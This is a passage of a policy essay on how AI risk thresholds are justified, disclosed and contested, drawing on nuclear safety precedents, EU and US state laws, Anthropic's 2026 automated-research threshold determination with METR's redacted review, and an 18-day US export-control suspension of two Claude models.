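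Developers have been more willing to publish data than reasons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a 123-page report on the model's behaviour and risks. That same spring, Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) welcomed Google's disclosure but called it "chilling" that the company alone had decided where to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and how to respond. They also criticised the industry's safety frameworks for ambiguous methods and reasoning.

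### What a justification needs

Suppose a regulator forbids the invented release. A full public justification would contain six things:

- The level: no release may add more than a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of the event.
- The harm it limits: a single event that kills 1,000 or more people anywhere in the world. Injuries and economic losses fall under other limits.
- The evidence: who produced the 0.1% and the 0.3%, from which tests, and what they assumed about attackers.
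- The alternatives rejected: a limit of one in 10,000, which would have tolerated too much, and one in a million, which nobody could have verified.
- The uncertainty: the 0.3% could be as low as 0.15% or as high as 1%, and the regulator kept a margin for that reason.
- The dissent: two of nine members would have allowed the release, because they expected the medical benefits to outweigh the risk.

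Publishing the rejected alternatives and the dissent matters most to the people who lost. The expert who wanted the release can see that the regulator considered her position and why it chose differently. The published uncertainties are most useful later, when people need to judge which new evidence should reopen the decision.

### Tolerable risk from nuclear power

Nuclear regulators have published justifications of this kind for decades. In the early 1980s Britain's state electricity generator applied to build a new type of reactor, Sizewell B. Sir Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, held a public inquiry into the plan. His 1987 report supported the station, but he thought the public had too little information about how officials judged nuclear risk. He recommended that the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on the levels of risk it considered tolerable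 for workers and the public.

The HSE did so in 1988, in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*. It invited comments and issued a revised edition in 1992. The main figures are yearly chances of death for one person:

| Yearly chance of death | What the HSE used it for |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that is tolerable for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that is tolerable for a member of the public near any large industrial plant |
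| 1 in 100,000 | The benchmark for the public near a new nuclear station |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable |

The HSE gave a reason for each level. One in 1,000 was about the most that people ordinarily accepted in the riskiest British occupations. The limit for the public was ten times stricter because the plant's neighbours had not chosen the risk and bore it for society's benefit. That limit was also close to the average Briton's chance of dying on the roads. A risk of one in a million was so small that people did not normally change their behaviour to avoid it. Between the upper limit and that level, an operator had to keep reducing the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

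The word "tolerable" was also chosen deliberately. The HSE distinguished tolerating a risk from finding it acceptable. People tolerate a risk to secure a benefit, on the understanding that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. An opponent of nuclear power could therefore accept the limit as a fair constraint on the industry without conceding that the industry was worth having.

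The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on safety goals after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. It held public workshops, published a draft in 1982 and tried out a revised version for two years before adopting a final policy in August 1986. The policy starts with two qualitative goals: a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life and health of any individual, and its risk to society should be no greater than that of other practical ways of generating electricity.

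The numerical limits follow from the written goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year, so the limit is 0.0005 × 0.001, or 5 in 10 million a year. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes, or about 2 in a million a year.

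The NRC explained that 0.1% was low enough for people near a plant to have no special concern about living there. It added that a somewhat higher figure would not necessarily be significant, acknowledging that 0.1% was not a natural boundary. It also discussed the uncertainty of its estimates and acknowledged that the goals left out sabotage because it had no basis for measuring that risk. Two commissioners, James Asselstine and Frederick Bernthal, published separate views with the policy, and Bernthal complained that the policy left too much unsaid.

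Because the NRC published its reasons, critics could see that its two numerical goals cover deaths but not contaminated land or abandoned towns. That gap was obvious after the Fukushima accident in 2011, which forced more than 100,000 people from their homes but caused no quick deaths from radiation.

AI regulators could copy the form of these documents more safely than their numbers. Nuclear engineers can estimate risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and nothing similar exists for AI. The NRC also excluded deliberate attacks, which are the reason many AI thresholds exist. But both regulators stated how much risk they would tolerate, and why, even though their estimates were poor.

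### What developers must publish by law

The EU, California and New York make developers publish something about their thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
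|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Developers with models above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Much the same group as in California |
| The public gets | Summaries of the framework and of each model report, where needed to assess or reduce the risks | The framework, reasons for material changes to it, and a summary of the risk assessment for each new model | Much the same as in California |
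| Developers may withhold | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Similar material |
| Exemptions | No summary for a model as safe as one already assessed | Smaller developers owe a short report without risk assessments | Universities doing academic research |
| Maximum penalty | AI Act fines | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

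The EU demands the fullest reasons, but mostly for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, rather than the public. A signatory must tell the office why it considers a model's risks acceptable, what safety margin it has kept, under what conditions that reasoning would fail, and whether outsiders influenced the decision to proceed. This covers much of what a good justification needs. Signatories need only publish a summary with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks.

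California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish more of their frameworks. A developer must describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds, and it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It must also follow its own framework, and the state can penalise it if it doesn't. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. But the risk need only be "foreseeable and material", so a developer can comply without stating what probability it accepts. It also doesn't have to publish the alternatives it rejected or the views of staff who disagreed.

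The bill New York's legislature originally passed would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. That ban would have forced someone to say publicly what "reasonable" meant. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the penalties and brought the text close to California's.

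SB 53 is most useful for its rules on redaction. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the original for five years. It must also describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, so that readers at least learn that something is missing.

### Anthropic's statement that it met a threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, one of its most important, and hardly anyone could check the grounds. Anthropic can meet this threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The worry is that models could improve faster than people can understand or control them.

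Anthropic made the announcement in documents for its public share offering. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of these documents. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November, it wrote that it had determined the threshold was met. Its stated reasons were its expectations for future models and the general pace of its progress, not the performance of current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

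A day before that last filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it said this assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research. But a reader who saw only the earlier statement would have got the wrong impression.

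A forecast is a good reason to act, because benchmark scores show how fast research was going when a model was being built, and a company that waits for them will act late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. In the filing, Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of the decision.

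The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days before the determination. METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they took no payment, although Anthropic let them use its models for free.

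METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 would not have surprised it. The estimate drew partly on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Scores on the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

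METR guessed, rather than measured, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight because a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run.

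These figures do not show whether Anthropic met its threshold. METR compared progress with a particular earlier period, whereas the policy compares it with both the progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. METR's central estimate is close to the required doubling, but its range extends far above and below that. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment and the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

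METR's public case is also weaker than the case it saw, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material included forecasts for future models, and Anthropic based its determination five days later partly on what it expected from future models. The public therefore knows the level, the conclusion and the general type of reason, but not the evidence needed to judge whether the reason was sound.

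### When secrecy is justified

Developers should keep some information secret to protect the public, such as the prompts that led a model to help with a biological weapon, or ways to defeat its safeguards. Anthropic gave a less straightforward reason for its redactions, telling METR that they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If AI research is already moving dangerously fast, helping competitors speed up could make everyone less safe, and it would also cost Anthropic money. Both reasons support the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which one Anthropic relied on in a doubtful case.

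The political theorist Dennis Thompson has argued that a democracy can legitimately keep a secret if it has openly decided what kinds of things may be secret and why. The public would not need to see AI developers' training methods to debate whether developers may withhold them. On this view, Anthropic's explanation of its redactions is a start, but Anthropic wrote the redaction rule, applied it to itself and faced no independent review.

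Instead of publishing all its safety information, Anthropic gives outside evaluators deep, confidential access and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of this information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an early trial of this arrangement, Anthropic shared drafts both with and without redactions, which lets an evaluator at least see what the public is missing.

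Readers with confidential access have already found problems that the public could not. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below a factor of two and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold already. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The public report left out the doubt about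 which side of the threshold the company was on. It is hard to see how admitting that doubt would have helped a competitor.

METR (2026) was more critical in an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since, but found that the report did not support it. The report relied on a small staff survey, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also published a second review covering the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. A reviewer who could only approve or reject the conclusion could not have reported any of this.

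But METR did not examine whether it was appropriate to leave out the non-public evidence on which the February report substantially depended, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For the November assessment, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This valuable right goes further than California's rule, which leaves the developer to describe its own redactions. METR still could not overrule a redaction. According to Brinsa, it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

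Members of Parliament have asked to be confidential readers too. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (2026), lists the definition of acceptable risk and the independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in British regulation. The committee's chair then asked Anthropic for METR's full assessment. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

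The chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He conceded that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is stronger. Anthropic's stated reason was that other developers might benefit, and they wouldn't if the committee kept the document confidential. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, but it would have to argue that a parliamentary committee is less trustworthy than an evaluator it chose itself.

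When evidence is dangerous or commercially valuable, having a reviewer read it in confidence and publishing a summary can be an adequate substitute for publishing the evidence itself. Someone other than the developer must choose the reviewer, who must have the right to see everything relevant, to publish disagreement and to have an independent body review the redactions. METR's arrangement with Anthropic in 2026 met only some of these conditions. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information, and METR neither asked for nor received access to test the unreleased models itself. Even a reviewer with all these rights gives people the decision goes against less than publication would, because they have to trust the reviewer instead of checking the evidence.

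The arrangement does not replace publishing reasons. The company can answer questions of value without revealing its training methods. These questions include why a doubling of progress is the right threshold, how much danger the company would accept beyond it, and why it will not stop alone. Similarly, the HSE could keep a reactor's detailed design from the public and still explain why a risk of one in 10,000 was the most that people living nearby should tolerate.

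### When a rival has already released a similar model

A developer's hope for a higher share price plainly fails the relevance condition. A harder case is the argument that a release poses little added danger (what policymakers call "marginal risk") because a similar model is already available.

The argument is strong, because a fair-minded person would want to know what difference a decision makes. Suppose a rival has already released a model that raised the yearly chance of the invented disaster from 0.1% to 0.3%. A second company's model would raise it only to 0.31%, because most of the people who would misuse it already use the first one. The second release would add 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 expected deaths a year. If it also brought a cure forward, refusing it would lead to deaths from the delay and prevent almost no harm. Health services reason in the same way when they compare a new medicine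 with current care rather than with no care.

The argument becomes a problem when every company uses it. If ten successive releases each add 0.02 percentage points to the yearly chance of disaster, each adds only 0.2 expected deaths a year compared with the models already on the market, and a regulator might approve each one. Together they raise the chance from 0.1% to 0.3% without anyone having decided that an increase of that size was acceptable. The experts were divided over the same increase when one company proposed it.

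The argument can also make a bad situation permanent. If two companies have released equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little. But if both withdrew, the risk would fall back to 0.1%. A person at risk could therefore reply that "someone else is doing it too" explains why one company's restraint would achieve little, but does not justify what the companies are doing together.

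It also matters whether the rival has released its model or merely might, because outsiders can check a release, while a prediction is easy to exaggerate. The rival may still be able to withdraw a released model if it runs only on the rival's own computers. If the rival has let people download the model, the danger is much closer to permanent, and the second company has a better argument.

Current rules allow limited versions of the comparison. SB 53 does not count the risk from information that a model provides if the public can already find it in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind, so a developer cannot cite a rival's chatbot. The EU Code exempts a model as safe as one already on the market only if the developer knows enough about the earlier model and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. If the earlier model was released after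 the Code appeared, it must also have passed a full risk assessment.

OpenAI's 2025 framework goes further by letting the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The public acknowledgement is important because it would let outsiders challenge the comparison. But each of the ten releases in the example might pass the test for overall risk.

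A rival's release is therefore relevant to whether a particular model would do much additional harm, but it is a poor reason for raising the threshold. A regulator could limit the total risk from all models and compare a model with its rivals only while the total is below that limit. It would need to publish the evidence that the models are similar and count each small increase in risk towards the total. Once the total reached the limit, a company could no longer justify its release by pointing to a competitor, and the regulator would have to deal with both companies.

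## Who can appeal against a threshold decision?

Published reasons help people find mistakes in a decision, and the appeal condition is meant to ensure that somebody can get those mistakes corrected. Current AI law gives most rights of appeal to developers and very few to the people exposed to the risk.

### Merits, legality and revision

Suppose a regulator refuses the invented release because the added risk exceeds its limit. The developer might appeal on the merits, arguing that the decision is wrong because better tests put the increase far lower. The body that hears the appeal looks at the evidence again and can replace the regulator's decision with its own.

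The developer might instead seek judicial review, arguing that the regulator acted unlawfully, perhaps by using a power it did not have or by ignoring evidence it had to consider. A court that agrees usually cancels the decision and sends the question back to the regulator, which may then reach the same result lawfully.

Periodic revision does not depend on a complaint. The body that set the threshold reconsiders it at fixed intervals, or when the technology changes.

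| | Appeal on the merits | Judicial review | Periodic revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may bring it | Usually the company that the decision binds, and anyone else the law names | People whom the decision affects closely enough to satisfy the court | The body itself, often after inviting comments from anyone |
| Grounds | The decision is wrong | The decision is unlawful, unfairly made or irrational | New evidence or experience |
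| Who decides | A tribunal or expert panel | A court | The body that set the threshold |
| Does the decision stand meanwhile? | Depends on the statute | Yes, unless the court suspends it | Yes |

An appeal on the merits suits the factual part of a decision. A panel of independent specialists may well judge better than a hurried regulator whether the increase is 0.2 percentage points or 0.05. But the limit is a value judgement, and if a body with a good claim to legitimacy chose it, five appointed panel members have no better claim to change it. People who think the limit is wrong therefore mainly need it to be revised periodically, with a right to be heard and a published answer. Judicial review will seldom help them because, like an appeal at NICE, it rarely extends to the threshold itself.

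### Contesting a classification in the EU

A model can come under the stricter rules of the EU's AI Act in two ways. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, as the Commission's *Article 52* explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It then considers factors such as the model's size, abilities and number of users.

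When notifying the Commission, a developer whose model exceeds the computation threshold can argue that the model is an exception. An inefficient training method, for example, might use a great deal of computation and still produce a model weaker than many below the threshold. The developer has to make that case, and if it fails to, the Commission rejects the argument and the stricter duties apply.

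A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons", according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, and the developer must wait at least six months after the designation. If the Commission confirms the designation, the developer must wait another six months from that decision before asking again. The Commission must consider each request but does not have to reassess the model, and the developer's duties continue in the meantime.

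Six months is long enough for a developer to replace a model before it may ask for a reassessment. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 by early November. But the delay stops companies from repeating the same request every few weeks. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left these steps in place.

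The procedure determines only which models fall under the stricter duties. Neither developers nor anyone else can use it to contest how much risk is acceptable. The Commission can revise the 10²⁵ figure as technology develops, but outsiders cannot compel it to do so.

### Fines, emergency orders and the Court of Justice

According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, a developer has more procedural rights when it faces a fine, which can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. New procedural rules have applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

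The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The draft had allowed 14, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The reply may run to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The developer receives every document mentioned in the findings, with other people's business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the evidence without redactions, provided they do not share it with the company.

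Before it opens proceedings, the Commission can also order a developer to keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer broke the law, which means the evidence suggests a breach but has not been fully tested. The regulation sets no time limit on such an order.

Other EU law fills part of that gap, because the AI Act gives model developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product surveillance. The authority must state the exact grounds for its measure. If the measure is too urgent for a hearing beforehand, the authority must hear the developer as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

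Downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, have a smaller role. They can lodge a reasoned complaint that a developer has broken the Act. If the complaint led to proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing them without a decision, but the regulation gives the complainant no access to the file. A complaint must allege a breach of the law, so a company cannot use one to object that a lawful model is too dangerous.

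A developer can challenge a designation, an emergency order or a fine in the EU's General Court, normally within two months. The judges can annul a decision if the Commission lacked the power to make it, broke an essential procedural rule, misread the law or misused its powers. On complex technical questions, they generally look for a manifest error rather than repeat the assessment.

The Court has more freedom when it reviews fines, because the AI Act gives it unlimited jurisdiction to cancel, reduce or increase them. This is the closest thing in the Act to an appeal on the merits, but it covers fines rather than assessments of risk.

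Going to court does not suspend the Commission's decision. To get a suspension, the developer has to ask for one separately and show that the matter is urgent and that the developer has an arguable case. Suing also does not use up the five years the Commission has to impose a fine, because that period is paused while the Court reviews the Commission's decision.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

The United States has no comparable procedure, and in June 2026 its government stopped access to two frontier models with a private letter. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that they were the same underlying model. The public could use Fable, which had extra safeguards. Anthropic had lifted some of those safeguards for Mythos, which only a limited group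 could use.

Officials soon believed that people could get around Fable's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that the White House asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had phoned the Treasury secretary about findings by Amazon's researchers. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power.

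At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that immediately required it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

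In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. The company considered the weakness minor and said rival models could already do what the government feared.

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out at the time. The public could read the letter from 16 June only because Bloomberg had obtained it. By then the order had cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models' safety.

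On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued. The American company builds software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. Anthropic did not join the case.

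Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, says the decision followed a review of the security concerns. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Accounts differ on whether any restriction remained. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that Commerce revoked the order, while S&P Global (2026) calls the change a partial reversal.

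In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau at Commerce. According to S&P Global, he said that no other department had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review. An ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well.

### Whether a court could have reviewed the order

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions cited in the letter. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including Russia and China, although Commerce's order covered people from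 every country.

Either provision seems unlikely to cover a person typing questions into a chatbot, who receives answers but never sees the model's code or its weights (the numbers that make it work). The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government could respond that a foreign laboratory can acquire some of the technology by training its own model on a very large number of answers.

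In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal basis plausible because answers that help someone build a cyberweapon might themselves count as controlled technology. He was less sure that this argument could support a ban on all foreign use. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the existing controls did not clearly cover it.

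A court would have had little power to settle the question. US agencies normally have to invite comments before they make a rule, and people harmed by an agency's action can ask a court whether it was arbitrary. Section 4821 of *Title 50* of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from both the comment requirement and this kind of review. A challenger can still claim that the agency violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers. Judges use the second claim, called "ultra vires" review, to hold exempt agencies to their statutes, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. Such a claim is hard to win, because the challenger must show that the agency plainly crossed a clear legal limit, not just that it made an ordinary mistake about the law or the evidence.

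Two companies lost appeals over US export controls in 2022. Changji Esquel, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, disputed the finding of forced labour that had put it on a US export blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2022), refused to suspend the listing. The same month, the D.C. Circuit (2022) rejected FedEx's challenge to being held liable for its customers' illegal exports.

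Legion's complaint also argued that the order exceeded the government's powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Its case looked stronger than those two because it was unclear whether using a model is an export. But Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which probably left the court with little to decide. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal about export licences as moot because the State Department had dropped the disputed policy by letter. A government can therefore withdraw an order before a judge rules on it and keep the power to issue another. Kessler told Congress that developers now knew his bureau could restrict their models if they did not follow the voluntary testing arrangements in the president's June order.

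The routes inside the agency were hardly more independent. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the application would have gone to the bureau that had just imposed the requirement. Export rules have also long allowed appeals within the agency. Pinkert and Blanford's *Judicial Review of Export Control Determinations* outlines these appeals under an earlier statute. Under the current rules, such an appeal goes to the under secretary, Kessler. To grant it, he would have had to overrule a letter signed by his superior, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

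### The case for speed and secrecy

If a model can help attackers break into hospitals or power grids, every extra day of access helps them, and advance notice would give them a reason to hurry. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the view that the conservative choice is a fast, sweeping suspension, with officials stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later. There is a reason for secrecy too, because a public account of how the safeguards had failed could have helped others defeat them. A mistaken suspension is also easier to undo than a successful attack. Sacks presented the order as a last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety.

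Critics mostly accepted that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic said so too, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein objected that the letter set no standard, and noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. The problem predates AI, and Moloney (2025) had already criticised Commerce's export blacklist for poor transparency, long delays and limited review by courts.

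The argument from urgency holds for the first few days and then weakens. By the second week, officials had time to give Anthropic written reasons, and could have done so in confidence. Even before the letter, the White House had time to ask Amodei to withdraw the model.

The argument from secrecy applies to the method of getting past the safeguards, but not to the standard the government used. Commerce could have announced that it would suspend any model that gave attackers substantially more help than models already available, without telling attackers anything useful. Anthropic could then have argued about whether Fable 5 met that standard, which is what it and the government disagreed about.

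### When the limit is too lax

Everyone who openly contested the June order wanted access restored. Anthropic objected, a customer sued, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter to Lutnick, as HEAL Security reports. Someone who thought Anthropic should never have released Fable 5, or that Commerce was wrong to lift the controls, had no comparable route. If the Wall Street Journal's account is right, a person who wanted action got it started by phoning the Treasury secretary, which few people can do. Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call.

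Part of the imbalance comes from the rules on who may sue. Judges generally look for an injury to the person suing. In the invented case, two added deaths a year spread over eight billion people raise each person's yearly chance of dying by about one in four billion. A developer can show the court a forbidden product and lost revenue, while a person at risk can show only that tiny chance, even though the total harm is the same as if two known people were going to die. Similarly, in EU courts, someone who challenges a decision addressed to another company usually has to show that it concerns them directly and individually, which they can't do by pointing to a disaster that could strike anyone.

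| Decision | Who can contest it as too strict | Who can contest it as too lax |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold that a developer sets for itself | The developer, which can rewrite it | Nobody outside the company has a formal right |
| The EU's classification of a model | The developer, through arguments, reassessment and the courts | The scientific panel can send the Commission an alert |
| The June 2026 order, or its lifting | Anthropic by applying for a licence, and customers in court on narrow grounds | Nobody had an obvious route |

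The scientific panel's alert is the most promising entry in the right-hand column, because independent experts can send one without showing that the model has harmed them. But an alert only informs the Commission, which can decline to act on it. Downstream companies can report that a developer has broken the rules, but they usually want more access to its models rather than less. Ordinary people can complain to national authorities about breaches of the AI Act, but the Commission supervises general-purpose models. Only a developer can request a reassessment, so a citizen who believes the Commission too quickly accepted a company's argument that its model is harmless cannot ask for one.

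This also affects decisions that nobody appeals. A regulator that expects to be sued over every strict decision but never over a lax one has a reason to lean towards lax decisions, even if it is honest and no company has lobbied it.

### Visible but not contestable

Much recent AI law gives the public, or at least the government, more information about AI systems. In *Between Niti and Nyaya* (November 2026), Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues propose a way to check whether people can act on that information. They distinguish procedural visibility, which lets a government see what systems it runs and who is responsible for them, from public contestability, which lets an affected person learn that AI influenced a decision, challenge the decision and get it corrected. They also separate an agency's duties from rights that a person can invoke. For example, the law may require an official to notify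 people but give them no way to complain if the notice never arrives.

The team tested the idea on North Carolina's use of AI in its own services. They interviewed nine members of the council that advises the state on AI, five before it released a plan in July 2026 and four afterwards. They also analysed 49 documents from 19 states, using language models to help sort the text. Researchers checked the results and judged the legal force of each provision themselves.

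North Carolina already required its agencies to inventory and monitor their AI systems. It also told agencies to notify people whom AI might affect, but the document containing that instruction stated that it created no enforceable right. Ways to challenge and correct decisions were still only recommended, with target dates of December 2026 for a feedback system and December 2027 for staff to handle complaints. A person who is refused public assistance can use the state's ordinary appeals, but someone who does not know that software was involved has little reason to question it.

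Gaikwad and colleagues suggest that inventories came first because a governor can order one and existing staff can compile it, whereas a right to sue needs a statute and a complaints office needs a budget. They warn of "legitimacy before protection", in which a published plan wins the public's trust before anyone can use it to correct a mistake. They present this as a risk to test and do not claim to have observed it. They interviewed only officials, so they could not tell whether residents trusted the state more.

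The study does not cover frontier models, but its four questions about any rule apply to them easily: who is affected, what harm is tracked, where people can complain, and who has the authority to correct the rule. California's SB 53 does reasonably well on the first two, since developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks. For complaints, a member of the public can report a serious safety incident to the state's emergency office. But nobody can use that channel to argue that a developer's threshold is too high, and no official has the job of correcting the threshold. SB 53 therefore comes much closer to meeting Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition than their appeal condition.

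The form of a right also affects how long it lasts. A 2024 federal memorandum required US agencies to notify people about their use of AI and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept the inventories and the right of appeal. A president can make such changes quickly, whereas a right in a statute takes longer to create and remove.

### Delay and expense

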